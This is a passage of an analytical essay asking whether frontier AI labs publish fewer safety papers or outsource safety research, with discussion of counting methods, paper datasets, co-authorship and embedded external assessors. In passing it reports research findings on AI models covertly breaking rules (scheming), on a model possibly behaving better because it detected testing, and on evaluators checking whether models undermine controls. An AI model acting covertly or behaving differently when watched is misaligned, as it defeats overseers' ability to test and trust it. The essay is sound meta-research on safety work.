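Very long author lists can also hide a lab's involvement. A user's post on an OpenAlex discussion group, *Affiliation loss in 100+ authors works*, reports that the index drops affiliations after the first hundred authors. Most safety papers have far fewer authors than that, but reports on large models can have several hundred. If a lab's staff appear after the first hundred, readers can't work out the lab's share from the index, and the lab may seem to have had no part in the paper.

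### Where a company begins and ends

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 but kept it separate from Google Brain, its other large AI group, until April 2023, when it merged the two as Google DeepMind. Delaney and colleagues counted DeepMind without Brain before the merger and the combined organisation after it. This follows the company's own structure, but it means that yearly counts from before and after the merger aren't directly comparable. A Brain team that published five safety papers every year would add nothing to the 2022 count and five papers to the 2024 count. This mattered little to Delaney and colleagues, who mainly wanted to know how the papers divided among subjects, but anyone who used their list to compare years would have to correct for it.

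Strauss and colleagues avoided the break by combining Google and DeepMind for the whole period, so their "Google DeepMind" category includes research from every other part of Google. Under fractional counting, it has 969 generative AI papers, against 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic. Some of that gap must come from comparing a whole technology company with two much smaller labs.

If we treat this merger as Rafols and colleagues treated those of the drug firms, we add Brain's papers to DeepMind's from the beginning. That is probably the best choice for measuring a trend, but some of Brain's papers are hard to identify, because an author who gave only "Google" as an affiliation in 2021 might have worked at Brain or anywhere else in the company.

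Many AI researchers have two employers. Strauss and colleagues gave each author a single affiliation, choosing one of the organisations in their study where they could. A professor at the University of Toronto with a part-time post at Google would count only as a Google researcher, since Toronto was not in the study. This is reasonable for comparing the eleven organisations, but it overstates the company's part in joint work. A paper by that professor and a Google colleague, for example, would appear to be Google's work alone.

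### How the counting rule changes the trend

The same papers can show different trends depending on whether we use full counting (the any-author rule), fractional counting, or a first-author rule, which credits a lab with a paper only if the first author works there.

Suppose a lab's researchers appear on three safety papers in year one. Paper A has five authors, all from the lab. Paper B has four authors, one from the lab, and its first author is an outsider. Paper C has ten authors, six from the lab, including the first author. In year two, the lab's researchers appear on one paper like A, three like B, and one like C.

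| Rule | Year one | Year two | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any author | 3 | 5 | +67% |
| First author | 2 | 2 | None |
| Fractional | 1 + 0.25 + 0.6 = 1.85 | 1 + 0.75 + 0.6 = 2.35 | +27% |

The lab's safety output has grown by two-thirds, by about a quarter or not at all, depending on how papers are counted. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The any-author count shows how much research the lab had some part in, while the first-author count is closer to how much it led. The fractional count is a rough measure of how much of the writing and experimenting its people did, though it credits all authors equally, so a student who ran every experiment counts as much as a manager who read the draft.

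The any-author count can also hide a drop in a lab's contribution. If the lab in the year-one example had one author on paper C instead of six, and an outsider was first author, the any-author count would still be 3, but the first-author count would fall from 2 to 1 and the fractional count from 1.85 to 1.35.

The choice is particularly awkward for anyone looking for signs of outsourcing. In the main example, joint papers rise from two out of three to four out of five, and the lab's share of first authorships on them falls from a half to a quarter. Rafols and colleagues took the same combination as evidence that drug firms were handing over the intellectual lead, but this lab led as many papers as before. A first-author rule would exclude the extra joint papers. Delaney and colleagues used a version of that rule, so their dataset is a reasonable guide to the research that labs lead, but not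 to how much they do under someone else's lead. Their version does count papers led by outsiders if the company puts them on its own website, so a lab could raise its total by linking to more of its partners' papers.

The counting rule also affects results from real datasets. Before any adjustment, Strauss and colleagues had 383 safety papers from the companies and 795 from the universities. Fractional counting cut the companies' total by a third, to 255, and the universities' by almost half, to 438. This raised the companies' share of the safety papers from 33% to 37%, although the papers were the same. ETO's dataset uses full counting and assigns many subsidiaries' papers to the parent company, so figures from one source can't simply be used to extend a trend from the other.

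### What counts as safety

AI safety research has no standard definition, as ETO notes. ETO's own definition covers research on making AI systems do what people intend in real-world use "with minimal adverse side effects". It includes work on bias, on explaining models' decisions, and on robustness, meaning a system's reliability on unusual or hostile inputs. It excludes most research on privacy and public policy. ETO trained a classifier on sample articles that its analysts had labelled by hand. Using this broad definition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that researchers released about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research.

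Delaney and colleagues used a much narrower definition, counting only technical research on developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. This excluded work on correcting systems already in use, on tools for regulators and on defending society against AI-enabled attacks. They read each paper's title and abstract, and the rest of the paper when in doubt. They then assigned each paper to the best-fitting of eleven categories and used a language model to check their choices.

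Strauss and colleagues included research on AI products after release, along with ethics, privacy and policy. They first kept any paper whose title or abstract contained a word from a long list, which included "safety" and "alignment" but also "control", "evaluation" and "testing". About half of the papers passed. A language model then rejected most of those, leaving 1,178 of the original 9,439. The paper calls this model o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini in different places, so the sorting would be hard to repeat exactly. They had no abstract for 92 papers, so those could be judged only by title.

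Titles were the only information Finke had for every item. A language model estimated the probability that each title was about safety, capabilities (what models can do) or something else, and Finke rounded the safety probability to one or zero. This method is quick and anyone can repeat it, but titles can be obscure, and rounding discards information about how uncertain each classification was. If ten posts each had a 40% chance of being about safety, we would expect four of them to be, but the rounded count would be zero.

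A company can also define safety for itself. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) says the company has published more than 300 papers on "AI responsibility and safety topics". Google lists this figure among its results "to date" without giving a starting year, a full list or its counting method, so the figure can't be turned into a yearly rate. The report shows a selection of 19 recent publications, from June 2024 to January 2025. Several would count as safety under almost any definition, such as one on whether weaker models can supervise stronger ones. The selection includes "Jumping Ahead", but also the technical report on Imagen 3, a model that makes pictures from text, and an essay on the use of AI in science. The research pages of Google's *Progress Report* (2026) give examples instead of a new total, including a partnership on AI for treating anxiety and depression.

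Google's figure doesn't contradict Delaney and colleagues' much smaller total, because the two counts define the company and safety research differently, and probably cover different periods. Two more titles from Google's selection show how the definition of safety research alone can change a count. "A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases in Large Language Models" would probably count for ETO and for Strauss and colleagues, since both include bias, but probably not for Delaney and colleagues, who were concerned with large-scale accidents and misuse. "Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants" would fit Strauss and colleagues' privacy category, but ETO's definition would probably exclude it.

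When measuring a trend, keeping the definition of safety research consistent over time matters more than how broad it is, but this is hard to do. Researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, and companies later used it to help make chatbots useful. Delaney and colleagues count such work as safety research but acknowledge that the boundary with capabilities research is unclear. Suppose a lab's researchers start treating the technique as ordinary product development and stop mentioning safety or alignment in their abstracts. A keyword search would then show safety research declining even though the same people were doing much the same work. Having people read the papers partly solves this problem, because they can recognise the work under a new description.

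But people can only sort the papers that their software has found. The first version of Delaney and colleagues' study included 61 papers, and the total rose to 80 after they discovered an error in their code. The missing 19 were almost a quarter of the corrected total, much more than the 9% fall in the drug firms' output.

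## Whether the labs publish less safety research

If the labs are handing safety research to outsiders, they should be publishing fewer safety papers of their own. The number of safety papers can change differently from a lab's total output and from safety's share of that output. A lab that cuts its output from 100 papers a year to 60, while safety's share grows from 20% to 35%, goes from 20 safety papers to 21. Most of the published evidence concerns total output, often for industry as a whole, and some concerns safety's share. There is the least evidence on the number of safety papers, although that number bears most directly on outsourcing.

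### The fall in 2024

Strauss and colleagues plotted the generative AI papers of five companies and six universities by year, using fractional counting. They found signs of a general decline from 2023 to 2024, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may be withholding research from competitors, and that it has changed from a pure research lab into one that also runs a product, Gemini.

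Some of the fall is probably an artefact of the index, OpenAlex. Output also fell notably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, and universities have little reason to publish less about language models while interest in them is booming. The number of papers in arXiv's AI section grew by 51% that year. OpenAlex had probably not yet recorded all the 2024 papers, or not yet linked them to the universities, when Strauss and colleagues searched it. Their data end in March 2025, which left little time for the index to be updated.

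Similar gaps appear at the end of the arXiv data in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026). Papers by academics and companies together normally made up 15% to 25% of each month's total. In December 2025, the last month of the study, Maganur and Kejriwal could identify only 12 among more than 3,000 papers, and they sensibly treated that month as incomplete. Papers with no known affiliation also rose over the full year, from 29% of the total in 2024 to 37% in 2025, so a count by affiliation can appear to fall in the most recent year just because that year is recent.

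But late indexing should affect companies and universities alike, so it doesn't explain why Google DeepMind's output fell further than the universities'. Unless OpenAlex was unusually slow to index Google's papers, part of the company's decline was probably real. Larger author teams also explain little of the decline. The average arXiv AI paper had 4.98 authors in 2023 and 5.32 in 2024, which would reduce each author's fractional credit by only about 6%.

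It is hard to say how large the real decline was. Strauss and colleagues give two different fractional totals for the companies' generative AI papers, 1,527 and 1,272, so small changes in their data don't mean much. The smaller labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, each averaged only about twelve papers a year, so three papers more or fewer would change a year's output by a quarter. The evidence for a fall at the frontier labs in 2024 is therefore mostly about Google DeepMind.

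### Conferences and preprints

Studies of AI conferences cover a longer period and also seem to show companies publishing a smaller share of papers. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024 for *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). Among the papers that reported experiments, the share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined.

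Coakley and colleagues suggest that "fewer industry-affiliated papers are now being published", but this doesn't follow from a falling share. The five conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024. Industry's share would have had to fall by more than about 45% for the number of industry papers to fall. If it fell by less, companies published more papers than before, but everyone else's output grew faster.

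This measure is also a poor test for outsourcing, because a company could replace all its internal papers with joint ones without lowering its share. The study leaves out some research that matters for safety, because it excludes the NeurIPS conference's track for datasets and benchmarks, a natural place to publish new tests of how models behave.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, measured industry's presence by the funders that papers acknowledge. Among about 49,800 papers from ten conferences, they found that the industry-funded share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

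In this case the number of papers may have fallen too. To make up for a drop from 11% to 9%, the ten conferences would have had to publish about a fifth more papers. Four of them are also in Coakley and colleagues' study, and those four together grew by only 7% from 2020 to 2022. The other six may have grown faster. NeurIPS isn't among the ten because the index that Gnewuch and Ruas used doesn't cover it.

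Funding acknowledgements are an odd way to measure in-house research, though. A company's own researchers have little reason to thank their employer for funding, so many of these papers probably came from outsiders with company grants. If so, the decline means companies were funding less outside research, the opposite of what we would expect if they were outsourcing it. The data also end in 2022, so they don't cover the period after ChatGPT made language models a major business.

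Gnewuch and Ruas think companies were moving from conferences to quicker and cheaper ways of publishing. Meta, for example, released its technical report on the LLaMA language model as a preprint. If other companies did the same, a count of conference papers would fall even if the companies were publishing as much as ever.

Industry as a whole shows no sign of publishing less AI research on arXiv. Maganur and Kejriwal found 1,219 AI papers with only industry authors in 2023, 1,902 in 2024 and 2,594 in 2025. The number grew by 56% from 2023 to 2024, or by 105% after they reassigned the papers with unknown affiliations. The higher figure depends on their small yearly samples of unknown papers, in which three were industry-only for 2023 and seven for 2024. If there had been five in both, the corrected growth would also have been 56%. Either way, companies were publishing many more preprints,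 and in the uncorrected figures their share of AI papers stayed at about 6% in every year from 2021 to 2025.

| Study | What it measures | Trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strauss and colleagues | Number of generative AI papers from selected companies and universities, by fractional counting | Down from 2023 to 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind |
| Coakley and colleagues | Share of experimental papers at five conferences with any industry author | Down from a peak between 2018 and 2021 |
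| Gnewuch and Ruas | Share of papers at ten conferences that acknowledge industry funding | 11% in 2020, 9% in 2022 |
| Maganur and Kejriwal | Number of arXiv AI papers with only industry authors, before correction | Up 56% in 2024 and 36% in 2025 |

These trends can all occur at once. Companies can publish more papers and still have a smaller share at conferences that are growing faster, and they can post preprints that they never submit to a conference. The arXiv count also includes every kind of company, from start-ups to banks, so it could rise sharply even if one frontier lab published far less. Google DeepMind averaged about 185 papers a year in Strauss and colleagues' data. If it had published half that many in 2024, the drop would have equalled only about 5% of that year's industry-only preprints, and other companies could easily have made up for it.

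### Safety's share of what the labs post

Finke counted the research on the labs' websites to measure what share of it was about safety. That share fell over time at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. Finke was surprised by the result for Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation of the three for taking safety seriously.

The samples are small. OpenAI averaged only about six posts a year, so reclassifying a single post could change a year's share by 17 percentage points. Finke fitted a separate curve to each lab's record, and the labs' 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, so the differences between labs are uncertain.

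Readers of the analysis raised two more serious problems. One was that Finke had left out Anthropic's separate alignment website. A reader used a language model to list some of the posts that appeared only there, and the list had at least fifteen entries, including "Subliminal Learning", "Inoculation Prompting" and the findings of an exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. A few were announcements or guides, but most would count as safety research under any usual definition.

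Leaving out that many posts could by itself create the decline. If Anthropic's main research page carried 30 items in a year and 12 were about safety, safety's share would be 40%. Adding 12 safety posts from the other site would raise it to 57%. At least some of the missing posts date from 2025, the end of the period, when the measured share was supposedly at its lowest. Finke accepted the criticism and planned a new version. Until a count includes both sites, the measured decline isn't good evidence that Anthropic was publishing less about safety, even as a proportion of its research.

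The other problem is harder to fix because it concerns the research that safety is compared with. Labs publish little of their work on making frontier models more capable, and Google DeepMind publishes a lot of research on scientific problems unrelated to those models. Safety's share of published research may therefore be very different from its share of the work on frontier models.

Safety's share of a lab's published research can rise because the lab has become more secretive. If a lab publishes 10 papers on safety and 40 on capabilities, safety's share is 20%. If it then publishes only 10 capabilities papers and withholds the rest, the share rises to 50% without any additional safety research. OpenAI's share might have risen because it was investing more in safety or because it was withholding more of its other research.

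The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses expert grades rather than paper counts. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine AI companies on evidence gathered up to June 2026. Technical safety research was one of four indicators in the existential safety category, along with a company's strategy for the most extreme risks, its internal monitoring and its support for outside safety research. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+ for the category, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F.

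An expert panel can give an important paper more weight than a trivial post, which is an advantage over counting. But the category grade combines four things, and a poor strategy can lower it even if the research is excellent. The grade also measures companies against an absolute standard at one moment, so a D+ doesn't mean that a company is doing less safety research than it did two years ago.

### The number of safety papers

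Strauss and colleagues' data come closest to showing how the number of safety papers has changed. They divided the five companies' safety papers by subject and year and found a "notable acceleration" in research on alignment and on testing and evaluation, the two subjects on which company safety research is most concentrated. The same dataset shows a fall in Google DeepMind's total output. However, the acceleration describes the whole period from 2020, so safety papers may still have dipped in 2024 along with the rest.

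Total output is a weak guide to safety output because most of the companies' papers are on other subjects. Safety made up about 16% of their generative AI papers by fractional counting, compared with 12% of the universities'. (The companies' figure would be 20% with the lower of the two totals that Strauss and colleagues give.) At those rates, a lab could halve its output without holding back any safety papers. It could also stop publishing safety papers and keep its total steady by publishing more on other subjects.

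Delaney and colleagues' list of safety papers covers only two and a half years, and DeepMind and Google Brain merged in the middle of that period, so it is hard to tell from the list whether output has fallen. None of these studies shows that the labs publish fewer safety papers than they used to, but they don't rule it out either, particularly for a single lab.

A fall in one lab's safety publications would be difficult to detect. If a lab publishes 12 safety papers one year and 5 the next, the drop could easily be chance. Even if its rate of publishing hasn't changed and each of the 17 papers was equally likely to appear in either year, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in seven. Uneven splits are more likely still when papers aren't independent, as when a team finishes several related papers together and releases them in the same month. Several years of decline,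 or a similar decline at several labs, would be much stronger evidence than a single low year.

### Findings that never become papers

Even if the labs are publishing fewer safety papers, they might not be publishing fewer safety findings, because they also put findings in system cards, posts on their own websites and reports on how people misuse their models. Paper counts leave out much of this material.

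Misuse reports contain information that would once have been more likely to appear in a paper, if it appeared at all. Strauss and colleagues describe a 2025 Anthropic report on people using its Claude models to run recruitment fraud, develop malware and manage networks of fake social media accounts for political influence. OpenAI regularly publishes reports on malicious uses of its models, and the Future of Life Institute lists this among the company's strengths.

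Counting these documents alongside papers would create new problems. A system card covers many tests, so counting it as one item would give months of work the same weight as a short blog post. The number of cards also depends on how often a company releases models. A lab that released twice as many models in a year would probably issue about twice as many cards, even if it ran the same tests on each and did no new research.

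A system card isn't a full substitute for a paper. A paper on detecting deception would normally explain the method in enough detail for other researchers to use it, and test it on more than one model. A card may report only how the company's latest model scored. As the field matures, we might expect labs to do more of this kind of testing, because a lab invents a test once but can run it on every later model. A lab could therefore put more effort into safety while publishing fewer papers on it, though outsiders would learn less from each hour of that effort.

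Companies' documents have not become more informative in every respect. A commentary from Fudan University on the 2026 *AI Index*, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much companies disclose about their models, fell from 58 to 40. It also notes that major developers now reveal less about their training data and the size of their models. These findings are a reason not to assume that research missing from journals and preprint servers has appeared in company reports instead, though neither shows that companies disclose less about safety in particular.

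### Papers and test results in China

In China, researchers are publishing more safety papers while the leading companies disclose very few safety tests. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives figures from the technology research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only 9 had a result available by launch.

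SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models. The companies may have tested some of these privately, so the figures measure disclosure rather than testing. The figures also cover only Chinese companies, so they can't show whether American labs are more open.

In China, by contrast, the number of safety papers has risen. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety, counts Chinese technical papers on the safety of frontier models. Its *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reported an average of nearly 15 a month over the previous six months. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia AI counted around 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026.

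The number of papers a month almost quadrupled in about two years. Some growth was to be expected because AI research as a whole was expanding, but arXiv's AI section only doubled between 2023 and 2025. The later figures are for single months, which conference deadlines can inflate. This makes the exact rate of growth uncertain, but deadlines alone are unlikely to explain a rise this large.

Most of this research probably doesn't come from the companies that build the models. Concordia AI identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, co-authored about one paper in ten. China's total could therefore keep rising even if Alibaba, DeepSeek and the other developers published no safety papers.

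## Who the labs write with and who leads

If a lab is handing safety research to outsiders, its name should appear on more of their papers, and its own staff should lead fewer of them. Rafols and colleagues saw both changes at the drug companies, though they had no baseline for lead authorship. Nobody seems to have published the same yearly figures for a frontier lab's safety papers. The available data allow a rough estimate of how often AI companies co-author papers with outsiders, but a few recent papers show that an author list can reveal little about who funded or directed the work.

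### Measuring co-authorship

The share of a lab's safety papers that have outside authors can stay the same even when outsiders appear to be doing much more of the work. Suppose a lab's staff appear on ten safety papers in a year, and six of the papers, or 60%, also have outside authors. Outsiders fill 20 of the 50 author places on the ten papers, or 40%, and are first authors on three of the six joint papers. A year later the lab again has ten papers with 50 author places, and six are joint, but outsiders now fill 30 of the places and are first authors on five of the joint papers.

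The share of joint papers can also rise when little else has changed. If two of the lab's internal papers each gain one outside author, the share goes from 60% to 80%, and the lab still does nearly all the work on both.

Maganur and Kejriwal's counts of AI papers on arXiv provide a baseline for the share of joint papers. In a normal month, 15% to 25% of the papers had both academic and industry authors, while about 6% had only industry authors. So roughly three-quarters of the papers with a known industry author also had an academic one. A frontier lab that wrote two-thirds of its safety papers with universities would be slightly below the norm for companies on arXiv, even though that share might suggest heavy dependence on universities. There is no similar baseline for lead authorship.

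### How much the companies share their papers

Strauss and colleagues mention in a footnote that they found "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the five companies and six universities they studied, but they give no figure. The remark covers only those eleven organisations, so a paper by Anthropic and the University of Oxford wouldn't count, nor would one by OpenAI and a nonprofit that tests models. Nonprofits and small research companies do much of the outside safety work that labs support, so the footnote is weak evidence about outsourcing.

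Their totals are more useful, but the labels are confusing. The 6,104 university papers and 2,157 company papers listed as "All Generative AI" add up to the study's total of 9,439 only with the 1,178 safety papers included, so the "all" figures must leave safety out. The fractional figures also leave it out, which is why the study seems to give two fractional totals for the companies, 1,272 without safety papers and 1,527 with them. Safety therefore made up about 17% of the companies' output, not the 20% implied by the lower total.

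| | Full count | Fractional count | Fractional as a share of full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies, safety | 383 | 255 | 67% |
| Companies, other generative AI | 2,157 | 1,272 | 59% |
| Companies, total | 2,540 | 1,527 | 60% |
| Universities, safety | 795 | 438 | 55% |
| Universities, other generative AI | 6,104 | 3,140 | 51% |
| Universities, total | 6,899 | 3,578 | 52% |

Comparing 2,157 with 1,527 would give 71%, but that sets the companies' non-safety papers against all of their papers. The correct figure is 60%.

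If $s_i$ is the company's share of the authors on paper $i$, and there are $N$ papers, then

$$\frac{\text{fractional count}}{\text{full count}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

The ratio is the company's average share of a paper's authors. On an average company paper, about 60% of the authors were from the company and 40% were outsiders. Every company paper has at least one author from the company, so more than 40% of the papers must have had at least one outsider as well. For safety papers, the minimum share with an outside author is a third.

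The ratio doesn't set a maximum for the share of joint papers. If a company had 100 papers, each with six of its own staff and four outsiders, the ratio would be 60% and all of the papers would be joint. The ratio would also be about 60% if 59 of the papers were purely internal and the other 41 each had one company author among forty, but then only 41% of the papers would be joint.

Even the minimum depends on good data. If OpenAlex has no affiliation for an author, that person probably counts as an outsider, which makes the company's share look too small. It is also unclear how the study counted papers that a company and a university wrote together. The four full counts add up to exactly 9,439, so either each joint paper went into only one column, or some went into both and the study has fewer than 9,439 distinct papers. Strauss and colleagues say they kept one record for each pairing of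 a paper and an institution, which suggests that they counted some papers twice.

Subject to those cautions, the companies seem to have worked with outsiders less on safety papers than on their other papers. Outsiders made up about 33% of the authors on the companies' safety papers and 41% on the rest. Both shares were higher for the universities, at 45% and 49%. If the companies had been handing safety research in particular to outsiders, we might expect their safety papers to have the larger share of outside authors.

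This is only weak evidence against outsourcing. It combines papers from more than five years, so it can't show whether the outside share was rising. Some of the safety papers also came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites and from Delaney and colleagues' list, and both sources favour work the companies led. For the same reason, the list can't show how often the companies lead their joint papers.

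### Routes to a joint paper

Outsiders and lab staff can appear on the same author list for very different reasons. The table describes the usual arrangements, though individual agreements vary.

| Route | Who pays | Who directs | Who may publish | Is it outsourcing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A lab's own fellowship | The lab | The fellow and a mentor from the lab | Both, normally with a public paper as the goal | Closer to temporary hiring |
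| Independent mentoring scheme | Mostly charitable donors | The trainee and the mentor | The trainee, though a mentor from a lab may need its approval | No |
| Research grant | The lab | The grant-holder, on themes the lab chooses | The grant-holder | Yes, if the lab would otherwise have done the work |
| Access to a model | The lab provides access, and the outsider pays for staff | The outsider | The outsider, but often only with approval if the model is unreleased | Usually not |
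| Contracted test | The lab, unless the tester declines payment | The tester, within a scope agreed with the lab | The tester, with the lab's approval | Yes, unless the tester is really independent |
| Position paper by several companies | Each author's employer | The lead authors | All of them, subject to their employers' rules | No |
| Author changes employer | The old employer, then perhaps the new one | Whoever led the project before the move | Usually needs the old employer's agreement | No |

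"Subliminal Learning" (2025) showed that a model can pass on a trait, such as a fondness for owls, through training data with no visible connection to it, such as lists of numbers. Its first two authors, Alex Cloud and Minh Le, were in Anthropic's fellowship programme, which pays people to do safety research for several months with a mentor from the company. Of the other six, Samuel Marks worked at Anthropic. The rest came from the nonprofits Truthful AI and the Alignment Research Center and from Warsaw University of Technology.

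If fellows count as Anthropic researchers, the company led the paper and supplied three of its eight authors, for a fractional credit of 0.375. If they count as outsiders, the company supplied one author, did not lead the paper, and gets a credit of 0.125. Counting them as outsiders could therefore make a lab that expanded its fellowship programme seem to be losing the lead on its joint papers, even though it was paying and supervising more people.

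Independent mentoring schemes produce similar author lists with less of the lab's money. MATS, the best-known scheme in AI safety, pairs trainees with experienced researchers, some of whom work at frontier labs. When a trainee writes a paper with a mentor from Google DeepMind, it counts as a joint paper for Google DeepMind, though the company may have contributed only some of the mentor's time.

Papers funded by a lab's grants are more likely to list no one from the lab as an author. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for academics, nonprofits and individuals to research how to control AI systems more capable than people. If a university team used such a grant for a project that OpenAI would otherwise have staffed itself, OpenAI would be outsourcing the work even if the paper listed none of its researchers.

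"Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training" (2025) was closer to an ordinary collaboration. OpenAI trained versions of two of its models not to break rules covertly. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to check whether the training had succeeded. For one of the models, o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, though part of the improvement may have come from the model detecting that it was being tested. A little over half of the nineteen authors were from Apollo, including the first, Bronson Schoen, and the last, Marius Hobbhahn.

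This paper counts as one for OpenAI under full counting, about 0.4 under fractional counting and zero under a first-author rule. By the measures used for the drug companies, someone outside OpenAI led the work. But only OpenAI could have trained the models, and Apollo contributed tests it had spent years developing, so the paper isn't good evidence that OpenAI had given up work of its own. The author list also doesn't show whether OpenAI paid Apollo.

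Joint work with the same partner can also be published in different places. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists three pieces of research with OpenAI. One is the arXiv preprint on anti-scheming training, another is on OpenAI's alignment website, and the third has its own website. A search of arXiv or OpenAlex might find only the preprint and miss the other two.

Position papers can increase a lab's count of joint papers without any research moving outside the lab. "Chain of Thought Monitorability" (2025) argued that developers should try to preserve people's ability to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. It had about forty authors, including researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Under full counting, each of the three labs is credited with a joint paper led by outsiders, because the joint first authors were Tomek Korbak of the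 UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni of Apollo. But the paper mainly set out a shared view and involved no large research project that a lab could have handed over.

Korbak and Balesni later moved to OpenAI, which dismissed them in October 2026. An analyst who looked up where they worked earlier that year, instead of using the affiliations on the paper, would count the paper as led by OpenAI. The opposite error occurs when a researcher finishes an internal project at a lab, joins a university and lists the new employer on the paper, which makes the work look like a collaboration. Strauss and colleagues say that academic experts "constantly move" to corporate labs and back, so such moves could affect a fair number of papers.

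### Work under contract

Contracts give labs more control over outsiders' research than the author list suggests. Strauss and colleagues say that academic partnerships usually limit access tightly and require the company's approval before publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes from its agreements with organisations that test models before release. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements and must get written approval before they publish. OpenAI says it reviews their drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

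The approval clause covers the testers' own findings, because OpenAI's definition of confidential information includes anything a tester creates or discovers using a non-public model. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it by the tester's proposed publication date, so a tester may have more freedom after the launch. But unreleased versions of the same model stay confidential, and the tester may have worked on one of those.

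OpenAI offers all of its outside assessors payment or free use of its models, and some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. Under some agreements, assessors keep the right to use the work for research, while under others OpenAI licenses that right back to them. The second arrangement implies that OpenAI owns the work and comes close to outsourcing as Grimpe and Kaiser define it.

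Even so, these tests rarely produce a joint paper. OpenAI summarises many of them in system cards, and some testers publish separate reports, as Apollo did on the o1 model. Outsiders also review OpenAI's own methods. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI estimated how dangerous they could become if someone retrained them for harm, and invited outside assessors to recommend improvements. Its paper and system card list which recommendations it adopted. Readers of those documents can see that outsiders influenced the research, but a program that collects only authors and affiliations would miss this.

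### Assessors inside the labs

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing in embedded assessors, outside evaluators who get some of the access that staff have. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's reason was that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people. METR can see that material and publish its own conclusions.

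The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports more of the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

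METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader range than the categories it had described three weeks earlier. The assessment had already started in August, so it probably ran under older terms.

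According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. METR is the only listed author, so the report adds nothing to Anthropic's count of papers or joint papers.

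OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Their terms differ, and some are stricter than METR's terms at Anthropic.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, due to start in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version of the review. Transluce says its access is "not comparable"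 to an employee's.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to find out whether its models try to undermine the controls on them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

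Some safety researchers think these conditions fall well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

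METR's work at OpenAI looks more like independent oversight than outsourcing, because METR sets its own priorities within the training run OpenAI chose for it to examine. Goodfire's work is closer to outsourcing. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings and will use them to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right even though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns.

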